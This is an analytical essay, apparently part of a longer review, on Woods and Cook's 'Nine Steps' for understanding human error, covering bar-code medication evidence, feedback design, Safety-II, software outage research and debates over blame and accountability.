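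These are substantial reductions, but neither study randomly assigned wards to use bar codes, so other changes may have contributed. Robert Chang, who reviewed the Poon study for *The Hospitalist*, points out that it measured potential harm rather than actual harm and compared early adopters with late ones. The hospital already had computerised ordering and bar codes in its pharmacy, so other hospitals might see different results. In the later study, nobody can separate the effect of scanning from that of automated dispensing.

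However, when Young, Slebodnik and Sands (2010) reviewed the research in *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, they found that bar codes did not unequivocally reduce errors but did reveal errors that standard methods missed. A hospital that relies on its own error reports could therefore appear to make more errors after introducing bar codes. Poon and colleagues avoided this problem by having observers watch the work both before and after.

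The improvements and the side effects can both be real, and the later study suggests how. After the change, nurses made errors with 13.0 per cent of the drugs they scanned and 19.5 per cent of those they didn't. All the potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. One would expect this pattern if scanning works and people sometimes bypass it, though the unscanned drugs may have been harder to give correctly for other reasons. Shortcuts were not limited to the early days of the veterans' software. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports similar behaviour observed at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016.

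The timing results in the Poon study fit one of Patterson's concerns. Timing errors fell by 27.3 per cent, but potentially harmful ones did not change significantly. Patterson and colleagues worried that nurses would put off other tasks to give drugs on time. Before the change, they had seen a nurse interrupt a drug round to fix the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. If a nurse postponed that task and the patient fell, a count of drug errors would not include the fall.

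*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards at a British hospital, only one of which used bar codes. Drug rounds took about as long on both, although scanning may have reduced the time per dose. Nurses using bar codes checked patients' identities more often. If they gave more doses in the same time, this would fit the law of stretched systems, but a difference between the wards' patients could also explain it.

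None of this refutes step seven, because Woods and Cook predict that change will create new ways to fail, not that failures will increase overall. That makes the step hard to disprove, and more useful as advice to look for new kinds of failure than as a prediction. A hospital could miss the unscanned drugs if it looked only at the average error rate, or reject a system that probably prevented many errors if it relied only on Patterson's observations.

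### Step nine: tame complexity through new forms of feedback

Woods and Cook think that people can adapt to a complex system only if they can see the effects of what they and others are doing. According to the slides, better feedback has four properties:

- It is integrated, showing relationships and patterns instead of separate readings.
- It is based on events, showing changes and sequences as well as current values.
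- It looks ahead, helping people judge what could happen next.
- It fits the context, including what the person watching expects and cares about.

The explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft illustrates the value of showing events. The 1994 edition of *Behind Human Error* reconstructs a critical computer display shortly before, during and shortly after the explosion, then graphs the pressure in the oxygen tank over the same period. A reader can see the whole change at once on the graph instead of comparing one screen with the next.

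Patterson and colleagues propose a display for hospital wards that would meet most of the four criteria. Coloured markers on the outside of paper charts used to show whether a patient had an urgent, new or discontinued order, or no change. With the new software, nurses had to open each patient's record to find out. The proposed display would show changes for many patients at once, to both nurses and doctors, so it would combine information, show events and draw attention to urgent orders. If it also included orders awaiting a pharmacist's approval, it would help nurses look ahead. The nurse treating the patient with chest pain could then have seen both drugs without searching another program.

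The researchers did not build or test this display. The four properties work well as a checklist for comparing designs, but a designer still has to decide which changes to show. If the display flagged every altered order, nurses might overlook the urgent ones. Installing the display would also be a change, so the hospital would need to watch for new side effects.

Managers need good feedback too, and sending them information faster is not enough. Staff at the chemical factory heard about the overseas fire promptly but saw no connection with their own machine. It would have been more useful to list the conditions that contributed to the fire and ask each plant which of them it shared.

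## How patient safety and other fields received the paper

The nine steps seem to have spread more through Woods and Cook's other work than as a list. The clearest use of the list itself is the set of Brazilian teaching slides on the paper, on the website of a medical school at São Paulo State University. The compiler translated "sharp end" as *chão de fábrica*, or factory floor, so the advice reads as guidance for industrial workplaces as much as for hospitals. The other direct descendant of the list is the ten-step version in the 2010 book.

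Citation figures are of little help in judging how the paper was received. Exaly's *David D Woods* (2024), an online list of 61 of Woods's papers with 5,109 citations in total, omits the 2002 paper. It includes several later papers from the same journal, so the omission probably reflects the website's coverage.

The authors' wider influence is easier to trace, although a work that resembles the nine steps wasn't necessarily influenced by the paper. In patient safety, the US government's website PSNet has helped to circulate their ideas. It recommended their *A Tale of Two Stories* even to readers who already knew the usual methods of accident investigation. Another entry, *Mistaking error* (2005), describes a handbook chapter in which Cook and Woods discuss how hard it is to identify an error.

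### From second stories to Safety-II

Safety-II studies how work usually goes well, as well as how it fails. Its advocates call the older approach of finding out what went wrong and preventing it "Safety-I". *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* (Sujan, 2018) describes the older view of safety as the absence of harm and the newer view of it as the ability to cope with the stresses of a complex system.

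Safety-II overlaps heavily with Woods and Cook's fifth step, and the two have a common history. Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, the study of how systems adapt to surprise and how to support that capacity. In 2006 Woods edited an early book on the subject with Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel, a leading theorist of Safety-II. Cook contributed a chapter on resilience and the "second story" to a 2013 collection about health care. Sujan cites the chapter when he reports that some people think patient safety has not improved partly because of incident reporting and root cause analysis, a standard way of tracing an incident back to its origins.

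Woods and Cook helped to popularise the study of ordinary work, but other researchers had studied it much earlier. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of the concept of human error in ergonomics, mentions a 1963 study of normal train driving and a 1974 study of how people solve real problems at work.

Woods and Cook wrote for people facing a well-known failure, who would begin with that failure and then study everyday practice. Advocates of Safety-II would study everyday practice whether or not anything had gone wrong. They would have far more cases to learn from, but no obvious way to choose among them.

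Sujan argues that hospitals learn about the wrong things and in the wrong way. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) set up a national system for incident reports in 2003, and by 2018 staff had submitted more than 4 million. The equivalent American system for aviation, which began in 1976, held about 1.25 million. The two industries differ too much for a direct comparison, but the NHS clearly had plenty of reports. Hospital staff told Sujan that their reports "disappeared into a black hole". Most did not know who read them or whether anyone learned anything from them. Risk managers usually controlled the process, while many of the improvements seemed to come from informal groups, such as colleagues who met over lunch.

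In Sujan's alternative, "hassle reporting", staff describe the problems they meet every day and how they get round them, and senior managers support them in finding solutions. Nobody has to confess to an error or describe harm to a patient, so Sujan expects people to be less afraid of the consequences. The nurse in the bar-coding research who had to search a second program for urgent orders could have reported a hassle with the software. On an ordinary incident form, he might have had to present himself as someone who had bypassed a safety check.

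Critics of Safety-II mostly accept that existing methods have disappointed, but they disagree about why. Mannion and Braithwaite (2018), in *Where is Patient Safety Research and Practice Heading?*, summarise several responses to their own earlier case for it:

- Andrew Carson-Stevens, Liam Donaldson and Aziz Sheikh think that incident reports contain essential information that health services have not yet used to full advantage.
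- Rebecca Lawton blames poor investigations and the failure to act on them, and not the ideas behind them. She warns that managers could turn Safety-II into more rules, by telling everyone to copy whatever they consider excellent.
- Kelly Smith and Annette Valenta point out that many people who work in patient safety trained in medicine, nursing, law or administration, but not in safety. They want the field to agree on a core set of skills and require certification.

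Mannion and Braithwaite agree that the older methods still have value. Their main reply is that people doing the work can correct a problem as it happens, while outsiders who prescribe solutions, including researchers, cannot.

The infusion case supports Lawton's side of the argument, because that inquiry began with a failure and still uncovered the wider problem. But few hospitals could do months of such work for every incident. A hospital might learn more by investigating a few incidents this thoroughly than by collecting thousands of brief reports.

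Most investigations fall well short of that standard and still end in the weak remedies that Lea and colleagues describe, such as reminders, retraining and new rules. Yet two-thirds of the recommendations that participants chose in their survey were medium or strong, although only half of the options were. This suggests that people do not necessarily prefer weak remedies. Real investigators may not think of stronger ones, or may lack the money and authority to carry them out.

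### Whether studying success makes patients safer

Sujan concedes that few studies provide rigorous evidence that Safety-II is beneficial. Most of the research describes how people adapt. In *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) looked for practical tools that health-care staff could use. They searched eight databases in February 2023, screened 5,298 records and found 22 articles about 16 tools. Nobody had evaluated five of the tools. Researchers who evaluated the other 11 mostly checked whether the tools showed how people really work or improved staff wellbeing, and few measured what happened to patients.

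Several of the articles concern Learning from Excellence, a programme that began at Birmingham Children's Hospital. Staff report a colleague's good work, and a small team discusses it with the colleague and the person who reported it, then circulates the lessons. In a survey by Kelly and colleagues (2016), 93 per cent of respondents agreed that such reports can improve morale, and 87 per cent that they can improve care. People who enjoy a programme may well overrate its effects, so the 87 per cent figure is weak evidence that the reports improve care.

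Jones and colleagues (2019) used the programme in a children's intensive care unit to praise staff who prescribed antibiotics to a gold standard or gave new ones on time. Consumption of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent, and of the powerful antibiotic meropenem by 17.6 per cent. Prescribing may really have improved, but drug consumption isn't a measure of harm. Staff were also praised for meeting an existing standard, whereas the point of Safety-II is to learn how people cope when the standard does not fit. This is close to the use of "excellence" that worries Lawton.

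One study in the review does report less harm to patients. At a British acute medical unit, McGregor and colleagues (2017) introduced a "save of the month". Staff examined a case that had gone well, identified what had helped and tried to make that happen more reliably, refining the changes in daily safety briefings. The study reported that the rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one unit, and cardiac arrests are uncommon enough that the rate could change a good deal by chance. It is also hard to tell whether studying successes made the difference, because the staff might have found the same changes to their routines by studying patients who had done badly. To show that studying successes works better, researchers would have to compare teams that started from successes with teams that put as much effort into studying failures.

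Birkeli and colleagues left out three established methods because other reviews already cover them. One is positive deviance, which means finding exceptionally good performers and spreading what they do. The review's results therefore do not establish whether learning from success works in general, but they do show how little anyone knows about the effect of these 16 tools on patients.

Researchers could measure harm on similar wards with and without a tool, much as others have compared drug errors with and without bar codes. Some supporters of Woods and Cook may be wary of such measurement. According to PSNet's *Behind Human Error, Second Edition* (2017), the book's authors regard approaches that focus on measuring adverse events as inherently limited. A hospital that measured only adverse events would miss a lot, but researchers can't tell whether the alternatives work any better without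 counting the patients who come to harm.

### Software outages

Woods and Cook took their ideas into software themselves. In a podcast for the technology publisher O'Reilly, they discuss SNAFU Catchers, a project on how internet companies deal with breakdowns. "SNAFU" is American military slang from the Second World War for chaos that everyone regards as normal. Woods thinks the term fits large computer systems, which seem to run smoothly from a distance while the people who run them constantly deal with faults. He and Cook therefore study how people catch problems, which applies the fifth step to a new industry.

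Woods advises following up small discrepancies early. He gives the example of NASA's mission control in its heyday, where staff treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until someone proved otherwise. If a team waits for definite evidence, the failure may already have spread. Woods accepts that most discrepancies are probably noise, so following his advice would probably mean investigating many false alarms. If the law of stretched systems holds, engineers will have little spare time for this.

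The consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs has brought this research into commercial practice. The reference list on its web page *Our Methods and Approaches* includes *Behind Human Error*, several papers by Cook and Woods, and John Allspaw's 2015 master's thesis on how teams resolve internet outages. The list does not include the 2002 paper, so the firm is drawing on Cook and Woods's wider work. It also draws on other people's work, such as the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. Researchers using this technique collect detailed accounts of particular events.

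The firm reports that researchers have tested its techniques in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and military systems. That is a good reason to trust the techniques for studying how people work, but it does not show that companies using them have fewer or shorter outages. Software companies are well placed to check this, because they usually record when a service fails and when it recovers.

### Whether to keep the word "error"

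In ergonomics, Woods's own field, which studies how to fit work and equipment to people, the debate about human error began before "Nine Steps". In 1983 Woods wrote a position paper for a NATO conference on human error, calling on researchers to look "behind human error" at how design leads people into mistakes. Hollnagel went further and questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon. Read and colleagues draw on this debate and on Woods and Cook's 1999 chapter, and conclude that the field should shift its focus from individual error to the failure of whole systems.

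They think that an accident can happen without anyone making an error. In 1997, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published a model of how this happens. Managers press for efficiency, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Each adjustment is normal and sensible, but together they can push the system past the point where it is safe. The Brazilian slides refer to this idea under step three.

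Read and colleagues also describe the benefits of the word "error". Everyone understands it, and an investigator who calls an action an error rather than a violation can protect someone from unjust blame. Lists of error types have also helped designers improve equipment and make it more tolerant of mistakes.

A researcher can doubt that "human error" explains accidents and still find it useful to classify what people do, as Hollnagel evidently did when he published a method for analysing errors in 1998. His method was the most cited of the twelve that Read and colleagues reviewed, with 1,149 citations by the end of 2020. It distinguishes the phenotypes of errors from their genotypes, as Woods and Cook do in their sixth step.

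David Embrey, who devised another of the twelve methods, and Neville Stanton suggest using the methods to identify possible errors instead of calculating how likely each one is. With Embrey's method, an analyst breaks a task into steps and asks what could go wrong at each. An analyst of a wartime cockpit might have written "moves the wheel control instead of the flap control" before any crew had made that error. This keeps the part of error analysis that helps designers and avoids the totals that Woods and colleagues consider misleading.

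It does not overcome Read and colleagues' main objection, that none of the twelve methods covers the whole system. Analysts nearly always apply them to people at the sharp end. Those people work under written rules, so analysts can easily find a standard they failed to meet. A manager who cannot afford more staff appears to be making a trade-off, but a nurse who skips a check to save time is making one too. Analysts could also look for errors by managers and regulators, but those decisions may date from years before an accident. Records of them may be poor, and people may have had many later chances to change the outcome.

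Read and colleagues acknowledge that systems only function, and that people decide whether to call the result a success or a failure. The new first step in the 2010 book, that human error is an attribution, therefore also applies to "system failure". The newer term encourages investigators to look further, but they can still stop too soon if they blame "the system" without saying which conditions somebody should change.

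Wording can affect policy. The US road safety agency assigned 94 per cent of crashes to the driver, and people have taken this to mean that human error causes 94 per cent of serious accidents. Read and colleagues say that people use figures like this to justify replacing humans with automation. But the figure cannot show whether automated cars would crash less often. That requires comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions.

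### Blame and accountability

Some people object that blaming systems lets individuals escape responsibility. Similarly, Western criminal law tends to assume that people act freely and rationally and are responsible for the results. Read and colleagues also cite Horlick-Jones (1996), who argued that blaming someone after a disaster helps restore the public's trust in experts. If so, an organisation that refuses to blame anyone may seem to be protecting itself.

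Woods and colleagues argue in their 2010 book that an organisation can stop blaming people and still hold them accountable. For example, it could require staff to explain what they did and help prevent a repeat, without punishing them for a bad result. Many organisations try to do this through a "just culture", which is meant to protect honest reporting while still responding to gross negligence and wilful harm. Someone then has to decide which actions count as negligent, and Woods and colleagues ask who has the right to do so.

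Judgements of responsibility can depend on who makes them. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, people who had been victims of a safety incident, or whose close relatives had, rated the staff's responsibility about half a point higher on the five-point scale, roughly twice the effect of changing the patient's outcome from no or low harm to death. Experts gave lower ratings than the public. They may have understood the circumstances better or sympathised with fellow professionals, but the survey data cannot be used to tell which.

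Joanne Travaglia, another commentator Mannion and Braithwaite discuss, thinks that the patient-safety movement has gone from disciplining individuals to disciplining systems without confronting the power of managers and senior professionals. Mannion and Braithwaite share her concern but are not sure how to equalise power in such a hierarchical field. Unequal power is a problem for second stories too. An investigator may record every pressure on a nurse, but the nurse is still at risk if the managers who created those pressures decide what happens next.

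A hospital could reduce this risk by having different people investigate the incident and decide on any discipline. Woods and Cook assume local rationality, but an investigator using their approach can still find that someone acted recklessly, because a person can have understandable reasons for taking an unacceptable risk. Before concluding this, the investigator should find out whether careful colleagues in the same position would have done the same.
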